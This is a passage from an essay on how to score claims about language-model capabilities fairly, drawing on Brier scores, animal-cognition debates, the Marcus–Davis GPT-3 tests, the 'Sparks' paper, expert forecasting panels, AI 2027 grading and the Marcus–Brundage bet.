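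The Brier score suits such claims because it rewards honesty. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a model has some capacity. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, where lower is better. If she says 0%, it is 0.30. Given what she believes, 30% has a better expected score than any other answer. On a yes-or-no scorecard, her best answer would be "no", the same as if she thought the chance was 1%.

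The Brier score still depends on the base rate. With 20 real capacities in 100, someone who gives every capacity a 10% chance scores 0.17, and someone who gives every capacity a 90% chance scores 0.65. With 80 real capacities, the scores swap. Neither person has distinguished one capacity from another. The useful baseline is someone who always states the base rate, which scores 0.16 in both cases.

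Now suppose a third person sorts the 100 claims. She gives 50% to 30 of them, of which 15 turn out to be real, and 7% to the other 70, of which 5 are real. Her score is 0.12, which beats the base rate because she told the cases apart.

### Forty claims and one release

These calculations give readers' average performance. To estimate how far luck could move a real record from that average, a scorer needs to know how many separate outcomes the record contains, which may be far fewer than the number of claims.

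Suppose an enthusiast lists 40 tasks that a company's next big model will manage. The model is equally likely to be a big advance or a disappointment. Each claim has an 80% chance of coming true if it is a big advance and a 20% chance if it is a disappointment, so before the release each has a 50% chance. If the claims were independent, she would usually get between 14 and 26 right. But they all depend on how good the model is, so she will probably get about 32 or about 8.

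The correlation between any two of her claims, ρ, is 0.36. A standard formula gives the number of independent claims that would produce an equally steady score:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.36) ≈ 2.7

If she had listed 400 tasks, the figure would be 2.8, so her list holds about as much evidence as three unrelated claims, however long it is. If she gets 32 out of 40, she was right about one release, which a coin toss would have got right half the time. A sceptic who lists 40 things the next model will not do likewise gets a high score from one correct guess if the model disappoints.

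Kurzweil's seven entries on the spread of small computers had the same problem, but readers could see that they overlapped. Claims about poetry, law and programming look unrelated, yet one model can settle them all. Even claims settled by different releases are not fully independent, because rival developers often adopt the same methods within a year.

### Which error deserves more fear?

Researchers who study animals have argued about the two errors for more than a century. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. For example, a dog may open a latched gate with its nose because it has learned by trial and error which push works, without understanding the latch. Morgan's canon resembles the parsimony principle that Summerfield and colleagues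 apply to language models. In *Ockham's Razor*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2026) calls anthropomorphism (crediting animals with human traits they lack) the "dreaded" error and the opposite mistake, "anthropodenial", the "less-dreaded" one.

Those who worry more about false positives can point to how easily people see minds in things. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people watched a film of moving shapes, and almost all of them described the shapes as agents that were, for example, fighting or chasing. People are surely even more likely to see a mind in a chatbot that writes "I think". Some psychologists also think that the evidence is often too weak to support the language based on it. Blumberg (2007), in *Anthropomorphism and Evidence*, complains that some of his colleagues use concepts such as fear "with reckless abandon".

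A third argument comes from statistics. A researcher usually starts from a null hypothesis, for example that chimpanzees do not know what others can see, and keeps it until the data count strongly against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. Psychology students learn early that a Type I error is worse, because it puts a false claim into the literature, whereas a Type II error only leaves a true one out.

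The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, accept this point but think sceptics misuse it. Failing to find a capacity justifies only withholding judgment. A sceptic who says the capacity is absent has made a claim, which is false if the animal has the capacity. Andrews and Huss call this false claim a Type IIA error and regard it as much more serious than a Type II error. If "Type II error" means only failing to reject a false null hypothesis, it is the milder mistake, but it doesn't justify denying the capacity. If it means accepting a false null hypothesis, both errors are false claims and neither is worse.

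They also ask why the sceptical hypothesis should be the null one. A textbook they cite advises choosing the duller outcome, but people disagree about which that is. Some would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds, and others would be amazed if such close relatives of ours lacked all our psychological traits. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, add that it makes sense to treat a null hypothesis specially within a statistical test, but that calling the simpler of two psychological explanations the "null" does not justify treating it the same way.

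Researchers slide quite easily from saying there is no good evidence for an ability to denying that it exists. In one set of experiments that Sober describes, an experimenter took food away if he saw or heard a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees chose ways of reaching that he could not detect. They may have formed beliefs about what he could see, or they may have learned which of his behaviours led to losing the food. According to Sober, sceptics such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli said only that the data did not require mind reading. But in a 2008 paper with a third author, they wrote of the human ability to reinterpret the world in symbolic terms that "Nonhuman animals didn't (and still don't) get it". Similarly, a scorer should not give the same mark to "there is no good evidence that the model reasons" and "the model does not reason".

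Signal detection theory can let a reader reserve judgement if she has two criteria. Suppose she credits a capacity when the evidence is above 0.75, denies it when the evidence is below −0.75, and otherwise gives no verdict. With a d′ of 1.5, she would give a verdict on about 57 cases out of 100 and be right in 50 of those 57, or 88%, whatever the base rate. The other 43 cases would have no answer, and a company deciding whether to release a model cannot always wait for one.

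In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Simon Fitzpatrick objects even to a canon that only asks researchers to withhold judgement on higher explanations, because it doesn't ask the same for lower ones. He argues that psychologists assumed for decades that conditioning explained all animal behaviour, though they had no direct evidence for this and nobody made them look for it. He would replace the canon with a rule that nobody should endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over the alternatives.

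Defenders of the canon reply that a strict rule forces researchers to design better experiments. Fitzpatrick's counterexample is Karl von Frisch, who spent decades establishing that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. Throughout that time, a simpler explanation was that bees followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that if von Frisch had accepted it at the outset, he might never have discovered the dance. Both sides could be right, since a researcher can demand strong evidence before publishing a claim and still spend years looking for it.

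Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor, so when they behave alike, a single inherited mechanism may explain both. This is one argument for crediting animals with human capacities, though Sober warns that it may make a capacity more likely without making it likely. The argument does not carry over to language models, which share no ancestor with us. They learned from human text, so we should expect them to sound like people whether or not they work like people, and the resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be in a chimpanzee.

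### Who knows the base rate?

Another argument for the canon rests directly on the base rate. Sara Shettleworth and Peter Carruthers argue that higher capacities are rarer in nature than lower ones, so an explanation by a lower capacity is more likely to be true before anyone looks at the evidence. If they are right, the base rate justifies a deflationary default about animals, just as it does for the reader who does well when 20 capacities in 100 are real.

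Fitzpatrick replies that nobody knows how rare such capacities are. Research on whether animals can reason about their own thoughts, for example, is still at an early stage, and the ability may turn out to be common because it is useful. He also denies that one rate fits every species. It is reasonable to doubt that fruit flies have the ability, but chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, who certainly do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further objection, from Irina Mikhalevich. If researchers choose the simpler explanation whenever a simpler and a more complex one both fit the data, simple processes will seem to be everywhere, and the researchers cannot then cite that apparent pattern as a reason for choosing the simpler explanation.

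The two readers with a d′ of 1.5 show how strong this effect can be when each estimates the base rate from his own verdicts. If 20 of 100 capacities are real, the deflationary reader credits 15 and the inflationary reader 59. If 80 are real, they credit 41 and 85. In both cases, each reader's estimate makes his own default look better than his rival's estimate would.

The two camps in AI are in this position. Someone who thinks that 20% of the capacities people claim for language models are real will prefer the deflationary default, and someone who thinks that 80% are real will prefer the inflationary one. Each can say that the other has assumed the answer. There may not be a single rate, because it depends on which claims are counted. A list drawn from company announcements would probably have a different rate from one drawn from viral posts. The rate also changes as models improve, so a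 default that did well with the models of 2021 could do badly with those of 2026.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on how common real capacities are, so the camps could compare d′ and *c* without agreeing on a base rate. But they would need cases where they agree on whether the capacity was present. They can probably find such cases when the claim is about performance. For instance, both camps could accept that a model can solve school word problems if it solves new ones written after its release. They have no such cases for reasoning or understanding, because they disagree about what would count as having either.

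## What does a fair scorecard require?

A scorer can make each decision in a scorecard before she knows which side it will help, even though she cannot settle what counts as reasoning. The procedure below orders the decisions so that she can do this.

1. Choose the claims by a written rule, and apply the same rule to both camps. Otherwise the sample will consist of the claims people happen to remember.
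2. Copy the exact words, the date and the surrounding paragraph, because later retellings tend to widen a claim.
3. Have coders (people who sort texts into categories) record the system, capacity, threshold and scope of each claim. If they don't know who wrote it or how it turned out, loyalty and hindsight cannot affect their reading.
4. Write the resolution criterion before looking at any results, so that the results cannot influence it.
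5. Test the system on new items, with prompts and tools good enough to bring out what it can do. This guards against contamination and poor elicitation.
6. Ask several judges to mark the answers separately, and report how often they agreed, since any one judge may be strict or lenient.
7. Allow the verdict "unresolved", so that nobody has to guess.
8. Score the claim against the systems of its own date. Score it again against their successors only if its wording covers them.
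9. Compare each record with that of a simple rule, because a favourable base rate can make any default look good.
10. Publish the claims, criteria, test items, answers and marks, including whatever the scorer threw out, so that others can find her mistakes.

The rule in step 1 can bias the result before anyone reads a claim. If the scorer picks the most shared posts, she again selects the bold claims that people tend to remember. She might instead take every sentence about a named model from the fifty most cited papers of each year, or ask a sceptic and an enthusiast to agree on a rule.

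Hiding the author is difficult too. Some coders will recognise a famous sentence whatever the scorer removes, and coders in 2026 know that models have improved. Researchers running drug trials sometimes ask patients at the end whether they think they received the drug. The scorer can similarly ask coders to guess the author. If they do much better than chance, she should report that the blinding failed.

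For step 9, a simple rule might be that whatever today's best model fails, the best model a year from now will also fail. A forecaster who can't beat this rule has shown no special insight into models, however many of her claims came true.

### Five sentences from two famous texts

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, attacked GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about GPT-4. Each text concerns a named model, so it should be fairly easy to score. But this report includes them because they are famous, which breaks step 1, so the results cannot show which camp has the better record.

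Each text contains several claims, and their scopes differ.

| Exact words | System | Threshold | Covers successors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is "not a reliable interpreter of the world" | GPT-3 | "Reliable", with no number | No |
| GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more" | GPT-3 | Any inference at all would refute it | No |
| More data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence" | Any model that differs by having more data | "Trustworthy", with no number | Yes |
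| GPT-4's performance is "strikingly close to human-level" | An early version of GPT-4 | "Strikingly close", with no number | No |
| GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed" as an early, incomplete general AI | An early version of GPT-4 | One reasonable way of viewing it | No |

Wording can decide a claim's score, as in the second and fifth sentences. "Nothing more" is so strong that a single real inference by GPT-3 would make it false, while "could reasonably be viewed" is so weak that almost no evidence could make it false. A scorer who ignored this difference would reward the Microsoft team for hedging.

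Both titles are bolder than the sentences in the table. According to the 2020 essay's subtitle, GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about", but Marcus and Davis found plenty of prompts that it handled well. Bubeck and his colleagues discussed GPT-4's failures at length, including its trouble with tasks that need planning ahead. A scorer who copied only the titles would therefore be scoring two different and much simpler claims.

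### What is left of the GPT-3 tests

Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Each test gave GPT-3 the start of a short passage to continue. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts, nearly all at two settings. One setting always produced GPT-3's most probable continuation, and the other allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis judged 71 continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed.

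Marcus and Davis printed six of these in the magazine, all failures. In at least two of the six, GPT-3 had given an acceptable answer at the other setting. In one story, a man stirs his lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. The magazine printed a continuation about the founding of the Cremation Association of North America, but at the other setting, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. In another story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. The magazine printed a continuation in which the door is cut in half with a table saw, but at the other setting, GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart. Readers can check this because Marcus and Davis published the full list, as step 10 requires.

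The list doesn't show how many prompts Marcus and Davis tried, though. They first tested their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly. They kept no record of those. They also wrote the prompts to be hard, and warn that the totals are "essentially meaningless".

We can still estimate how many dropped prompts it would take to overturn the verdict that GPT-3 was unreliable. Suppose "reliable" means clearly wrong at most 5% of the time. Seventy clear failures would then need at least 1,400 runs, which is 1,243 more than the list contains. At two runs per prompt, Marcus and Davis would have had to discard about 620 prompts that GPT-3 always got right, which is hard to believe of what they call "haphazard experiments". If the limit were 20%, about 97 discarded prompts would be enough, and they may well have dropped that many. But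 few people would call an adviser reliable if he were clearly wrong one time in five. So the first sentence in the table is probably true for prompts of this kind, though the tests are little evidence about ordinary requests.

This calculation cannot fully make up for the loss of step 4, because anyone who chooses a threshold today can look up the 70 failures first.

Step 6 is still open. New judges could mark the 157 continuations with the labels and comments removed, and they might disagree with some of the original marks. Any judge would presumably fail the continuation about the cremation association, but other cases are less clear. GPT-3 suggested spreading rain-soaked flour on a table and putting a fan on it, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure, saying that wet flour has to be thrown away. They also failed a continuation in which a diner asks his neighbour to share a spoon,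 saying that nobody does this in a restaurant.

Step 5 is no longer possible because OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, but some evidence about elicitation survives from 2020. GPT-3 had declared a character dead after he drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it. When testers turned the story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. Their reply is a good defence of "not reliable" but not of "no idea", because a model that answers correctly under one wording may have the knowledge and fail to use it under another.

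*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar experiment using examples from an earlier critique by Marcus. The writer told GPT-3 that the physicist Stephen Hawking was answering the questions, and GPT-3 got them right. The writer took this as proof that Marcus was wrong. The result is better evidence that the prompt mattered, because a few good answers under one prompt do not show how often GPT-3 would fail under others. The claim that GPT-3 learns correlations "and nothing more" is still unresolved, since both camps can explain both sets of answers.

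### Did the successor improve?

Only the sentence about more data covers later models. In 2022 Scott Alexander ran the six published failures on a newer version of GPT-3 and judged four answers correct, one questionable and one wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that this test could reveal only improvement, because it left out the questions the old version had answered correctly. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three others join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five.

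They therefore ran 80 of the old prompts on the same version, text-davinci-002.

| Year | Tests | Reasonable | Clearly wrong | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

With samples this small, chance could easily produce a gain of five points. Screening the prompts against a version of GPT-3 had also made the 2020 score too low, which may account for part of the gain. But Davis and Marcus found the newer answers much less bizarre, and strict right-or-wrong marking doesn't record that. They marked one answer about a missing soup spoon wrong only because it ended by suggesting a fork.

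None of this settles whether more data produces trustworthy intelligence, because OpenAI had probably also changed the training method, and nobody has said how trustworthy is enough. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists later tests of GPT-4 and o1-preview on mathematics and science problems. New problems avoid the risk that test material has leaked into the training data, but their results cannot be compared with the 2020 scores.

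Marcus and Davis also wrote that giving GPT-3 a hundred times more data than GPT-2 helped "only a bit". OpenAI published GPT-2, so anyone can still run it to get the baseline for step 9. But the comparison would be unfair to GPT-3, because the screening removed prompts that GPT-3 could handle and kept any that only GPT-2 might have managed.

### What is left of the "Sparks" tests

Bubeck and his colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing and never released to the public. OpenAI trained the model further before release, so anyone who tests the released GPT-4 is testing a successor with the same name. No independent tester has been able to carry out step 5 on the version the claim describes.

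The Microsoft team tried to avoid contamination. They couldn't see GPT-4's training data, so they distrusted standard benchmarks and made up many tasks of their own. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, and to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. But invented tasks have no agreed marking scheme, and the team judged the answers themselves. They acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. For many tasks they show only one answer, so readers can't work out a success rate.

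A scorer could still do some of the missing judging. She could collect answers to the same tasks from people and older models, mix them with GPT-4's, remove the labels and ask judges to rank them. She might decide beforehand that GPT-4 counts as "strikingly close" to human level if judges prefer the human answer at most 60% of the time. This would cover only the tasks that the team chose to publish, so the claim about GPT-4 in general would remain unresolved. The claim about general AI would also remain unresolved unless the coders agreed on what general AI is.

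Both sets of writers also had a stake in the answer. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Marcus was running his own AI company, Robust.AI. This is a good reason to hide the writers' names from coders, though it doesn't make either text wrong.

### Forecasts with the question fixed first

Much of this trouble disappears if people answer a precise question before anyone knows the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel that does this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings about superintelligence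 from the heads of AI companies.

The panel answers new sets of questions at intervals. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one set, about how AI might speed up AI research. The forecasts are dated, so nobody has to rely on an expert's memory of what she expected. The panel has also written 1.7 million words so far explaining its forecasts, which might show whether she was right for the reasons she gave.

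People can still dispute a question after it has been fixed. Somebody will have to decide what "substantially help" means, perhaps soon, since TNW reports that OpenAI made a claim about one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Summaries can also lose detail. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post about one survey made forecasters sound more bullish on AI than the full report did. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells the services of human forecasters, but readers can check its complaint against the published report.

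Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. This limits how well a single result can distinguish between experts. If each expert's forecast is a bell curve of the same width, and the experts' central estimates are spread equally widely around their average, the average log-likelihood ratio between two randomly chosen experts is 1, so one resolved question typically shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 2.7. Several unrelated questions would separate them well.

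### Opponents who looked for a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on a study together. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one from 2023 with 22 participants, some concerned about the danger AI poses to humanity and others sceptical. The concerned group gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

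The Forecasting Research Institute measured how useful a question was for testing each person's view. In an example published with its data, Eve puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% and the chance of a serious cyberattack by 2030 at 15%. She would still say 3% after such an attack, so the question can't test her view. Suppose Frank also puts the chance of an attack at 15%, but his risk estimate starts at 20% and would rise to 50% after one. To be consistent, he must lower it to about 14.7% if there is no attack, since 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 14.7% ≈ 20%. Eve and Frank could therefore agree on the wording of the criterion but disagree about whether it tests anything.

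Neither group moved much towards the other, and one of the best questions they found was expected to close only about one point of the 20-point gap. They also had trouble with wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong was unsure whether one criterion required an AI system to break into secure computing clusters, which would be much harder to meet than the other conditions.

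Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) traces the remaining disagreement to the long-term future of AI and to the burden of proof. The groups were closer on the long-term danger than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The disagreement about the burden of proof is about what to assume by default, so a forecasting question that closes in 2030 can do little to settle it.

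### Forecasters who graded themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed story about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. It included many numerical predictions that the forecasters could check later. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures.

The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The project grouped them into categories such as computing power and revenue, and averaging over the categories gave 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters prefer the category averages because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they don't regard as the best sign of progress. That preference is sensible, and it makes their own record look worse. The choice matters because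 a stretch of the story that takes two years at full pace would take 41 months at 58% and 29 months at 84%.

METR's time horizons, one of the best-known measures, had two scores. At an 80% success rate, they had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' central model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters had published, which contained an error. A scorer who holds forecasts to their original wording would have to use the published curve. The central model also deserves some credit, but in a separate row, because readers in April 2025 never saw its curve.

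AI 2027 also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. The forecasters had fixed their criterion in advance, as step 4 requires, but OpenAI later found faulty problems in the test, and a good programmer might not have reached 85% on it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which other forecasters also overestimated the best score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the best model got 81%. But the same forecasters underestimated the leading companies' revenue by about half, so whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on the question.

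In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise may reflect faster progress, but the forecasters had also split one measure into two and removed the old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, on which AI had lagged behind. The old and new figures therefore do not measure the same thing. The forecasters disclose these changes, and dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it would bias a scorecard.

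The predictions without numbers were harder to grade. The forecasters marked several "fairly accurate" without having said beforehand what would count, and admitted that one long passage was easy because it was already true when they wrote it. Another passage predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling its user to die. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded incidents that users had provoked, and the forecasters couldn't decide how much this incident counted. They were right to leave the question open. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay predicting general AI by 2027, likewise leaves four of its eight verdicts open or too early to call, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

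### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus agreed to a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that was meant to test general intelligence itself. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Most adults could do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

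If Marcus loses, he would donate $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he would donate $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is over 91%. Both men promised to donate the same sums even if they won, so the odds reflect Brundage's confidence more than any financial risk. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance.

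These terms improve on those of the bet on image generators in one respect, because Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance what the result would mean. Both accept that eight tasks out of ten would be strong evidence of general AI, so neither can win and then find that his opponent had been arguing about something else. They also limited each task to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so that nobody can win with a system built at great expense for a single task.

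This agreement leaves a good deal to judgment at the end. A panel that both men accept will have "broad discretion" to decide what counts as Oscar-calibre and how far somebody may adapt a system to a task. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended so much on the harness that the panel may have to rule on whether a harness is part of the system. The two men had to clarify the terms soon after publishing them, when Daniel Litt objected to the mathematics task, which asked for the conversion of arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check. The two men narrowed it to proofs that build on material already in computer libraries, and suggested that success would mean 20 out of 20.

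Brundage wins if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must complete at least one of the three prize-calibre ones. If AI completed only the other seven, Marcus would win even though AI could write legal briefs, summarise novels and produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code. A scorecard should therefore record all ten verdicts as well as the winner.

### Is it worth the trouble?

The most common objection to strict criteria is that they leave out what people most want to know. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" (that it has the aims its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong. Even then, an incident can show only that one model was not aligned. The claim that a model understands language has the same problem. The scorer can mark such claims unresolved and score any testable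 predictions that the people who made them drew from them. This will disappoint people who want the argument about understanding settled, since most of it stays unresolved, but it stops either side from counting a benchmark result as a victory.

Coders will also disagree about scope. Suppose two coders sort 50 claims by whether they cover successors, and agree on 40. That sounds good, but if each of them says "covers" 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

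κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A kappa of 0.52 leaves the scope of many claims in doubt. The scorer could then mark each disputed claim once under each reading. The dispute matters only if the verdicts differ, in which case the claim is unresolved. The sentence about more data would probably end up unresolved, since one coder might take it to cover only models trained like GPT-3 and another every model trained on text.

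The amount of work is a serious problem. To have an 80% chance of telling a camp that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, a scorer needs about 385 independent claims from each. If three coders and three judges each spend an hour on each of the 770 claims, the work will take about 4,600 hours, or more than two years for one person working full time, not counting work on the new test items. Claims about the same model are not independent, so the scorer would need more than 385 from each camp. Language models could do some of the coding, and people could check a random sample of it, but a model with information about the outcomes would reintroduce hindsight bias.

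Collecting forecasts before the outcome is much cheaper, because the forecasters can write the criteria themselves and nobody has to reconstruct what they meant. This doesn't help much with claims made in 2020. People who can't afford a full scorecard may do better to audit one important claim carefully than to score a hundred poorly.

A good score may also fail to carry over to different systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters. The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025, so their short-term records give no reason to prefer one group's much higher estimates of the danger from AI over the other's. Even if one group had done better, its skill at guessing next year's benchmark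 scores might not help it predict systems built in a new way.

A scorer can test this objection by ranking forecasters on the questions that closed early and checking whether the ranking predicts who does well later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to do something similar as the questions for 2030 close. The institute wants to know whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight, and whether the best of them hold different views about the long-term risks.
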